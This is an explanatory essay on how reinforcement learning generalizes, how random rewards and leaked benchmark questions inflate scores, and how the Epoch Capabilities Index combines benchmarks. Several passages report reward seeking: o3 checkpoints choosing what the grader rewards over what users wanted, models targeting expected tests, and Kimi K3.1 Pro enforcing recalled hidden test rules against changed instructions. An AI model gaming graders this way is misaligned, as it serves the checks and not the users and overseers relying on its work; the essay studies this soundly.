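In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever was puzzled that models had strong test results but weak economic effects. Sutskever gave the example of a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded, but gave more attention to another explanation, the choice of training tasks.

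In pretraining, developers use nearly all the text they can get, so they have little to choose. In reinforcement learning, they have to decide which skills the model practices. They want good scores at release, so they ask what training would help with the evaluations. Sutskever thinks they do this inadvertently. Training toward evaluations would matter less if practice on one task improved a model's work on many others, but he also argues that models generalize much worse than people.

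Sutskever compared a competitive programming student who practices for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorizing the techniques, with one who practices for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem and then generate variations.

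Sutskever argued this point rather than measuring it, and his account of the laboratories rested partly on what others had said. He also left the most important quality in his comparison undefined. When Patel asked what the second student had instead of all that practice, Sutskever called it the "it" factor. Patel also suggested that pretraining might be another form of the 10,000 hours, with the practice already contained in the text.

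### The case for varied environments

Patel suggested in the interview that if contest problems don't teach a model to improve a large codebase, developers could also build environments that reward good applications. The modest version of this proposal assumes only that models learn the tasks they practice, while the stronger version claims that enough variety teaches skills that carry over to tasks outside the training set.

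Reed attributes a version of the stronger claim to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended it by analogy with pretraining around the time of GPT-2. GPT-2, a 2019 model, learned to predict varied web text and could then attempt tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Ege Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, also considers variety essential for generalization, though Mechanize has a commercial interest in laboratories buying more environments.

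Reed finds the analogy weak and argues that if reinforcement learning generalized well, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. Patel takes the companies' spending as evidence against generalization, reasoning that they would have little reason to pay to teach models each piece of office software in advance if models could soon learn on the job. But Patel concedes that teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every customer's model learn it separately. A company that believed in generalization would also buy many environments, since variety is supposed to produce it, so the spending is compatible with both views.

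Two experiments test transfer more directly, though they concern behavior rather than problem-solving ability. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations and found that behavior also improved beyond the traits it had trained. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own synthetic scenarios. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step (51,200 attempts in total). The model improved in domains left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks. It also became less likely to misbehave when a prompt assigned it a bad persona.

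The gains were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their scenarios weren't good enough for these models, which also had less room to improve. So behavior trained with reinforcement learning can generalize to new domains, but not reliably. Telling the truth about a medical result is also much like telling the truth about a school report, while the step from contest programming to maintaining a large codebase is probably bigger.

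GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which came almost a year after Sutskever's interview, is better evidence of ability on unfamiliar tasks. But OpenAI hasn't published a controlled comparison that would show whether varied reinforcement learning caused the high score.

### Rewards from a coin toss

When a model's score rises during reinforcement learning, the grader may have contributed little to the gain. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on the same problems with several different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, the test set of 500 competition problems.

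| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing: each attempt had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 points |

The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards produced. Llama and OLMo-2 models, however, improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and the OLMo-2 models gained substantially only when the rewards were correct.

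Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to a safeguard in GRPO called clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 50% can move between 40% and 60%, and if random updates carry it past either limit, clipping pushes it back toward the middle. A token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping pushes it back up after a large fall but never down after a rise. Over many updates, the tokens the model was already likely to write become even more likely.

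Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even when the rewards were uninformative. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it were right 28.0% of the time.

The switch to code can't account for the whole gain. If every answer had used code and code answers had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen from 49.4% to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Random rewards added 21.4 points, so the answers must also have improved in some other way.

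### Memorized problems

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model had memorized benchmark problems. They gave the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words of a MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". It correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the right answer, 7. (The number 24 has eight divisors, and the problem excludes 1.) Llama 3.1 8B continued the same words with a different problem.

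The researchers repeated this test on whole benchmarks. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Llama were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published in May 2025, after the Qwen model's release, that model didn't reproduce the rest of any problem exactly and answered 2% correctly.

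Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fit the same explanation. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025. In Shao's experiments, random rewards raised the model's score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the training data, rewards other than the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

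To see what reinforcement learning does without memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations. They trained the model on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems. Because the answers had many decimal places, a grader that demanded an exact match would almost never have given a reward. The researchers used partial credit instead:

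*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

where *a* is the model's answer and *b* the true one. (A tiny constant in the second denominator prevents division by zero.) An answer of 100.5 to a problem whose true answer is 100 earns about 0.75.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best result the original model had reached in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The model thus learned from correct rewards something it couldn't easily have produced before.

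Wu and colleagues conclude that memorized problems are the main cause of the strange gains on MATH-500, and that these results rule out the model's mathematical strength as the explanation. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty. For example, writing code without running it may help less with the arithmetic.

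The way the test was run explains part of the gain too. Qwen's base models scored much lower when researchers wrapped the questions in the official chat format. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only returned the model to the level it had already reached without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar point about reinforcement learning studies in general. They argue that if training has supposedly improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original with a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add.

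Later research hasn't settled how much each cause contributes. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) offers a mathematical model in which such rewards can help even without leaked problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), training two versions of OLMo-2 on identical attempts with identical random rewards changed them by different amounts, so the state of the starting model also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that the question is open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It does report agreement that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

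These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were trained far more briefly than leading models, so the 21-point figure is weak evidence of how large any such effect would be in leading models. The results matter more for the research literature, because many new training methods have been tried mainly on Qwen models and old mathematics benchmarks, where a method could look successful without teaching any mathematics.

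### What varied training selects for

Random rewards amplified habits the model already had. The same thing happens with informative rewards, except that useful habits grow faster. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to describe this. With each batch of attempts, a behavior receives a push of

Δ*θ* = *κη* · *π* · *Ā*

where *π* is the share of attempts that contain the behavior, *Ā* is their average advantage, and *κη* is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Advantages within a group average zero. If attempts with the behavior score *g* standard deviations above the others, their average advantage is therefore (1 − *π*)*g*, and the push is proportional to *gπ*(1 − *π*). For the same *g*, a behavior found in half of all attempts gets a push about 25 times as strong as one found in 1% of them. A good strategy that the model rarely tries can lose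 to a worse one that it uses all the time. The Beam team, which compared its predictions with the results of 318 training runs, found that frequency and reward together predicted changes in behavior better than frequency alone.

Varying the training environments changes which behaviors a model practices. If a developer runs 10,000 attempts in one environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to succeed. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick has only 100 chances, while a strategy that works everywhere still has 10,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for measuring these pressures on behavior. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favors strategies that work across environments.

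This supports Amodei's side of the argument, because arithmetic, planning and checking one's work are useful in many environments. But every environment also has a grader, so working out what the grader rewards is useful everywhere too. For example, a model repairing a program could think through how people will use the program, or it could guess which tests the grader will run and make sure those pass. Both strategies earn rewards, but only the first helps a user whose needs go beyond the tests. Both also raise benchmark scores, including scores on control benchmarks, because those have graders too.

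*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, uses a simplified mathematical model to examine when the second strategy comes to dominate. The rarer the strategy is at the start, the more environments this takes, but with enough variety it eventually happens. The result assumes that thinking about the reward helps the model on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay warns against taking its details too seriously. One reader commented that arithmetic also generalizes well but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

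Apollo Research and OpenAI have directly tested whether reinforcement learning strengthens a model's habit of satisfying its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The results don't contradict each other, because the two models differ in their training tasks and probably in how much reinforcement learning they had. Training on checkable tasks can strengthen the habit, but it doesn't always.

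## Leaked test questions and what new questions show

Test leakage occurs when a benchmark's own questions, answers or hidden tests enter a model's training data, as the ZebraLogic puzzles did with Olmo 3. After a leak, the developer can no longer say that the test questions are new to the model, as a developer who trained only on similar problems could. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so they have to look for traces of a leak in what the model writes.

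### Test questions that models write out

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests whether base models reproduce benchmark questions when they keep generating text after an answer. An evaluator usually shows a base model several solved examples and then a new question. Because the model has learned only to continue text, it often answers and then generates another question in the same format. Evaluators normally cut the output off after the answer, but the researchers let it run to the length limit and compared every extra question with the benchmark's test set, ignoring questions that were already in the prompt.

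ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Baidu, solved one HumanEval problem in this way and then wrote out the next four in the test set, in order, each with the benchmark's own solution. The model even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of them, a problem about counting mangoes in a fruit basket. A model could produce a similar problem by chance, but it is very unlikely to make the same typo in the same place.

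An output counts as a match only if it contains the complete question, all of its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, all in one place. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count, and neither does a different program that would pass the same tests. A match is therefore stronger evidence than the completions that Wu and colleagues got from Qwen2.5 by giving it the first 60% of each problem.

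The researchers ran four open base models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of test items each model reproduced on four of those benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | GPQA (main set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
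| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 34.6% |

A match doesn't always indicate a leak. Each of the four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ in one word. In one sentence, Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always got the easier cases. The other sentence in the pair replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that sees one sentence of a pair can write the other without having trained on it.

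None of the models reproduced a complete item from HellaSwag, PIQA or MATH-500, but that doesn't prove the training data were free of those questions either, because a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

### How much the leaked questions are worth

To estimate how far a score depends on leaks, the researchers define an Anti-Hack score, which counts every reproduced item as wrong:

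*A* = (*c* − *c*ₗ) / *N*

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *c*ₗ is the number of those that were on leaked items, and *N* is the size of the whole test. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, DeepSeek's score falls from 77.95 to 76.48, Tencent's from 79.86 to 78.55 and Xiaomi's from 80.01 to 75.03. ERNIE's falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which takes it from first place among the four to last.

This method assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked question without having seen it. For the leaks that the researchers found, the Anti-Hack score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and sometimes a very loose one. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score drops from 100% to 3.66% because it reproduced 158 of the 164 problems. It solved all six of the others. On GSM8K, where its score drops by 74 points, the published figures imply that it got about 92% of the reproduced questions right and about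 86% of the others.

The six-point difference probably understates the leak's effect, because ERNIE may have trained on the other questions too and reproduced them imperfectly. On OpenBookQA, for example, it wrote out 89.0% of the questions word for word, but only 85.4% with the right options and answer. Undetected leaks still get full credit, so the lower bound holds only if the continuation test found every leak. ERNIE's fall to last place thus doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four models. DeepSeek's result is more informative. Removing every detected leak lowers its score by only 1.5 points, so leaks of this kind can't explain much of its score.

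### Recalling rules from hidden tests

Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to carry out on a computer's command line and grades the results with tests hidden from the model. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they found that in 23.3% of attempts, the model cited grading rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the rule.

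*Benchleaking* repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and found apparent hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. Prompting the models to list their instructions raised the counts to 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't mention vocal ranges, yet K3.1 Pro listed the exact range that the hidden tests check for each voice.

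Some of these cases may be good guesses, since any music student learns the usual ranges of a choir. An automatic judge also decided what counted as a hidden rule, and K3's six cases suggest that a model sometimes guesses one without a leak. The results on the edited tasks are harder to explain as guesses, because a model inferring sensible requirements from the task should have adapted when the task changed.

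*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. The recall therefore probably entered after pretraining, possibly through reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own tasks or close copies of them. A model could learn from its rewards that a certain vocal range passes, without reading the tests.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

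OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems to create SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons for dropping the benchmark.

The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work the description didn't mention. One description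 covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check that two other faults have been fixed.

About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos scored 93.9% in 2026, so it must have solved more than 50 of the faulty ones. Some can be solved by a lucky guess or by inference from a project's conventions, and the engineers may have been too strict. But a model trained on the official repair could reproduce the required function name.

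OpenAI found signs of such knowledge in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark, and an experienced Django programmer might remember it too. Even if recall explained all 31 successes, it would account for only 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's 80% score, though it may have helped on other problems too.

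The evidence of direct exposure is stronger. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts, while another model checked that GPT-5 didn't give too much away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official repair exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the code that another repair had changed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, gave details of the description and the repair, including line numbers. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI didn't publish a count of such cases, so they don't show how many points this added.

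OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning turned up fewer and milder signs of leakage there. Five months later, it audited Pro's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review judged 27.4% of them broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and others were loose enough to pass incomplete repairs, so it is hard to know what a perfect score would be. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

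### Why rewording a question is not enough

If leaked questions inflate a score, the natural remedy is to ask different ones. The cheapest way is to reword the old questions and see whether the score falls. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, write the difference between a model's score on the original questions and its score on the new versions as

Δ = *τ* + *b*

where *τ* is the advantage from having seen the originals, and *b* is the difference the same model would have shown without having seen them. If the new versions are harder, *b* is positive, and the score drops even when nothing has leaked. An evaluator observes only Δ.

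Comparing scores on original and reworded questions also misses most of the effect a leak can have. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models on 100 public questions, then tested them on those questions and on paraphrases the models had never seen. Measured against questions kept out of training, the leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on the paraphrases. Comparing the two versions would reveal only the six-point difference. They estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect, with a wide interval of 50% to 113%.

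Their audit of five open models on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge found no advantage for the original wording. Given the fine-tuning experiment, this shows that the models didn't depend on exact wording, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they had trained on the questions. A better check needs new problems with new answers.

### New problems of the same difficulty

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the data company Scale AI, describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote them without help from language models. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit by selling them. That is $4 a share, so each share must sell for $44.

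The researchers tried to keep *b* close to zero. They matched the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems, compared with 4.4 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

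Some newer models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly all of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower, and Microsoft trained the Phi models heavily on synthetic data. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.6. This suggests that memorization was part of the cause, though practice with similar problems could produce the same pattern.

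The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues favor the explanation that a model that can do the arithmetic doesn't need to remember the answer, so a leak adds little to its score. The developers may also have filtered their data better, but Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the weaker models had done more than memorize the test. Phi-2 dropped by six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

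### Checking whether new questions are harder

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) formalized such checks in *Benchmark Inflation*. Their "retro-holdout" is a set of new questions, written after a benchmark's release, that could plausibly have been part of the original. They required the set to pass four statistical tests, which they applied to new questions for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

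The most important test compares the difficulty of the old and new questions. Models trained before TruthfulQA came out can't have learned from it, so they should score about the same on both sets if the sets are equally hard. In another test, a language model trained to tell the two sets apart was right only 53.7% of the time, close to chance. People who saw two old questions and one new one identified the new one 31.3% of the time, slightly less often than they would by guessing. The last test compares how similar in meaning the questions are to one another.

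The researchers left out the TruthfulQA questions that its creators had selected because an early version of GPT-3 got them wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can filter new questions in the same way. The same problem affects other benchmarks whose creators discarded questions that the models of the day could solve. Replacement questions written without that filter will tend to be easier.

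Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4. Yet GPT-4 showed little sign of overfitting on GSM1k. The type of question may explain the contrast, since a model can work out an arithmetic answer it has never seen, but a question about a misconception largely tests what the model has read.

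Passing the four tests doesn't prove that the questions are equally hard. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference in difficulty was more than seven points, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Those models are also much weaker than GPT-4, and questions that are equally hard for a weak model may not be equally hard for a strong one. This problem grows as models improve, because no strong model predates the well-known benchmarks.

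Contests offer a simpler way to get new questions. Problems from a competition held after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data, and the organizers write and check them anyway. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), LiveCodeBench applies this idea to programming by recording when each problem appeared. An evaluator can then count only problems newer than the model. The 2025 AIME provided new problems for testing Qwen2.5. However, contests vary in difficulty from year to year, and a new problem may still use a familiar trick.

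### Coding tasks with changed requirements

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, avoids leaked solutions by using new tasks. According to Epoch AI, people wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 active software projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects. People also wrote the graders, which check what the software does instead of how the programmer built it, and this should prevent failures like the one involving `get_annotation`.

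Once a benchmark is in use, though, its tasks stop being new. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which takes 89 DeepSWE tasks and changes either the requirements or the starting code. A changed task might require lowercase filenames. The tests change to match, so a model that repeats the old solution will fail.

The *Benchleaking* team ran two open models on both versions with the same software:

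| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* interprets the drops as overfitting to the original tasks. That may be right, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder by adding requirements that a model could fail to meet. MaxxBench has no equivalent of the difficulty test for retro-holdouts. It would be useful to test a model that finished training before DeepSWE's release. If its score also dropped by about 14 points, overfitting would explain little of the other models' drops. The difference between the two drops is well within the noise for 89 tasks, so the results don't show that Kimi, which recalled hidden rules on another benchmark, had overfitted more than DeepSeek.

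Both models still solved more than 60% of the changed tasks, so most of their ability carried over, whatever they had memorized about the originals.

### Private benchmarks lose their usefulness too

If leaks were the main reason that scores bunch together near the top, benchmarks with private questions should hold out longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such a difference among 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart, and measure this with the index

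*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculate the error from the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. On such a test, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 88% give an index of 0.84, which they class as high saturation, while 92% and 75% give 0.11.

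Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Private and public benchmarks did not differ meaningfully. A benchmark's age and size best predicted saturation. Older and smaller tests were more saturated, although the effect of age alone was not statistically significant.

This is evidence against leakage as the main cause, because nobody can train on a private question that its owner has never shared. Models could still have been prepared for the kind of test, since practice on synthetic questions modeled on a private benchmark's published description and a few examples would help with the hidden questions too. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimization against a fixed format causes much of the saturation. Wider ability would also raise scores on both public and private benchmarks.

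The evidence is limited, however. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a different result for one of them would change the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. The index also measures how close together the top scores are, not how fast they rose, and its absolute values depend on the square-root rule. Using all 400 questions instead of their square root lowers the index for the 92% and 88% example from 0.84 to 0.03. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is much more stable than their labels.

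Answers can also reach a model even if the test questions don't leak. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five routes and argue that keeping a test private closes only one.

| What reaches the model | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The test question | A public benchmark copied into a web archive | Keeping the questions private |
| The question's source | Published case reports behind a private medical test | Checking the sources, or asking questions that combine several |
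| A later outcome | News of a discovery that the test asks the model to predict | Questions still unresolved at the training cutoff |
| The pattern | New word problems that follow a familiar template | Changed names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| The answer, during the test | A software project's history that contains the repair | Isolating the test and reading the logs |

GPT-5.2's memory of Django's release notes is an example of a source reaching the model. The last route involves no training, so new questions don't help if the answers are on the computer where the model takes the test.

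### Fresh tests of the leading closed models

The continuation test works on base models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release. Outsiders can test only the finished models, which are trained to stop after an answer. The companies run some checks themselves. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, noted evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Pro, and that Anthropic's launch page for Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned screens that had flagged some SWE-bench problems. Both companies still reported their scores on these benchmarks.

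New tasks are therefore the best available evidence. DeepSWE, a software benchmark, came out in May 2026, a month after GPT-5.5. VentureBeat reported that in the first results, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 54%. The 14-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 can't come from leaked DeepSWE solutions, because both models came out before the benchmark. It could still reflect training on many similar software tasks.

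Smaller models did far worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat took this as a sign that some mid-tier models had benefited from easier and possibly contaminated tests. But difficulty alone could explain the zero if every task was too long for a small model to finish.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published another set of new tasks in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares several models' scores with those on the previous version of the benchmark:

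| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

The drops by themselves are weak evidence of leakage, because Cognition made the new tasks harder on purpose. The model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, and the grading standards are higher. The drops also varied in size. The six models were within eight points of one another on the old tasks but are spread over 22 points on the new ones. Developers of the models that fell furthest may have trained them on data more like the old tasks, or those models may cope less well with large changes. Telling these explanations apart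 would require new tasks the same size as the old ones.

Private company code offers the strongest protection against leaked solutions. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks such as correcting a company's billing or migrating its customers, in codebases that the testers licensed and that aren't on the public internet. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, far below Fable 5's 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but the tasks and models differ, and Real-SWE's ten tasks are too few for close comparisons. Fable 5.1 very probably didn't rely on memorized solutions for the tasks it solved.

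## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise together

A model that has learned to reason better should improve at physics questions, programming and logic puzzles, while practice on GPQA-style questions should help mainly with GPQA. So if a new model improves on only one test, its developer has probably prepared it for that test. Wider ability seems the simpler explanation when a model improves on 30 tests that have little in common.

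Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores mostly reflected separate practice for each kind of test, one might expect a larger gap between those two figures.

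Release dates inflate such correlations, however, because a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. Suppose coding and translation skills were uncorrelated among models from the same year, but developers improved both each year by one standard deviation of that year's spread. Across six years of models, the two skills would have a correlation of about 0.74.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

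The most widely used attempt to combine many benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predict the model's score as

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard tasks.

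Suppose *α* is 2 for three benchmarks, and a model's successor raises *C* from 1 to 1.55:

| Benchmark | Difficulty *D* | Score at *C* = 1 | Score at *C* = 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.5 | 95% | 98% |
| Middle | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Hard | 2.5 | 5% | 13% |

An improvement of 0.55 raises scores by 25 points on one test and three on another. The best models improved by about that much each year in Ho's data, and the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about the same.

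Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if a third model shares benchmarks with each. The researchers estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Because the data don't determine a zero point or a unit, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. They didn't use release dates in the estimation, so the steady rise in capability over time comes from the scores themselves.

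Practicing for a single test has little effect on the index only if enough other tests are informative. Suppose a developer practices only for the middle benchmark and raises that score from 50% to 75%, while the other two stay at 5% and 95%. With the difficulties and slopes held fixed, the best-fitting capability is about 1.46. The model gets credit for more than four fifths of a year's progress because the other two tests are too easy or too hard to lower the estimate much. If there were ten middle benchmarks and the developer practiced for one of them, the estimate would rise only to 1.05.

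### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI rescales the results for its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A step of 0.55 on the original scale is about 13 points on the index. By June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four to receive a score.

| Record-setting model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
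| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last two values come from Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

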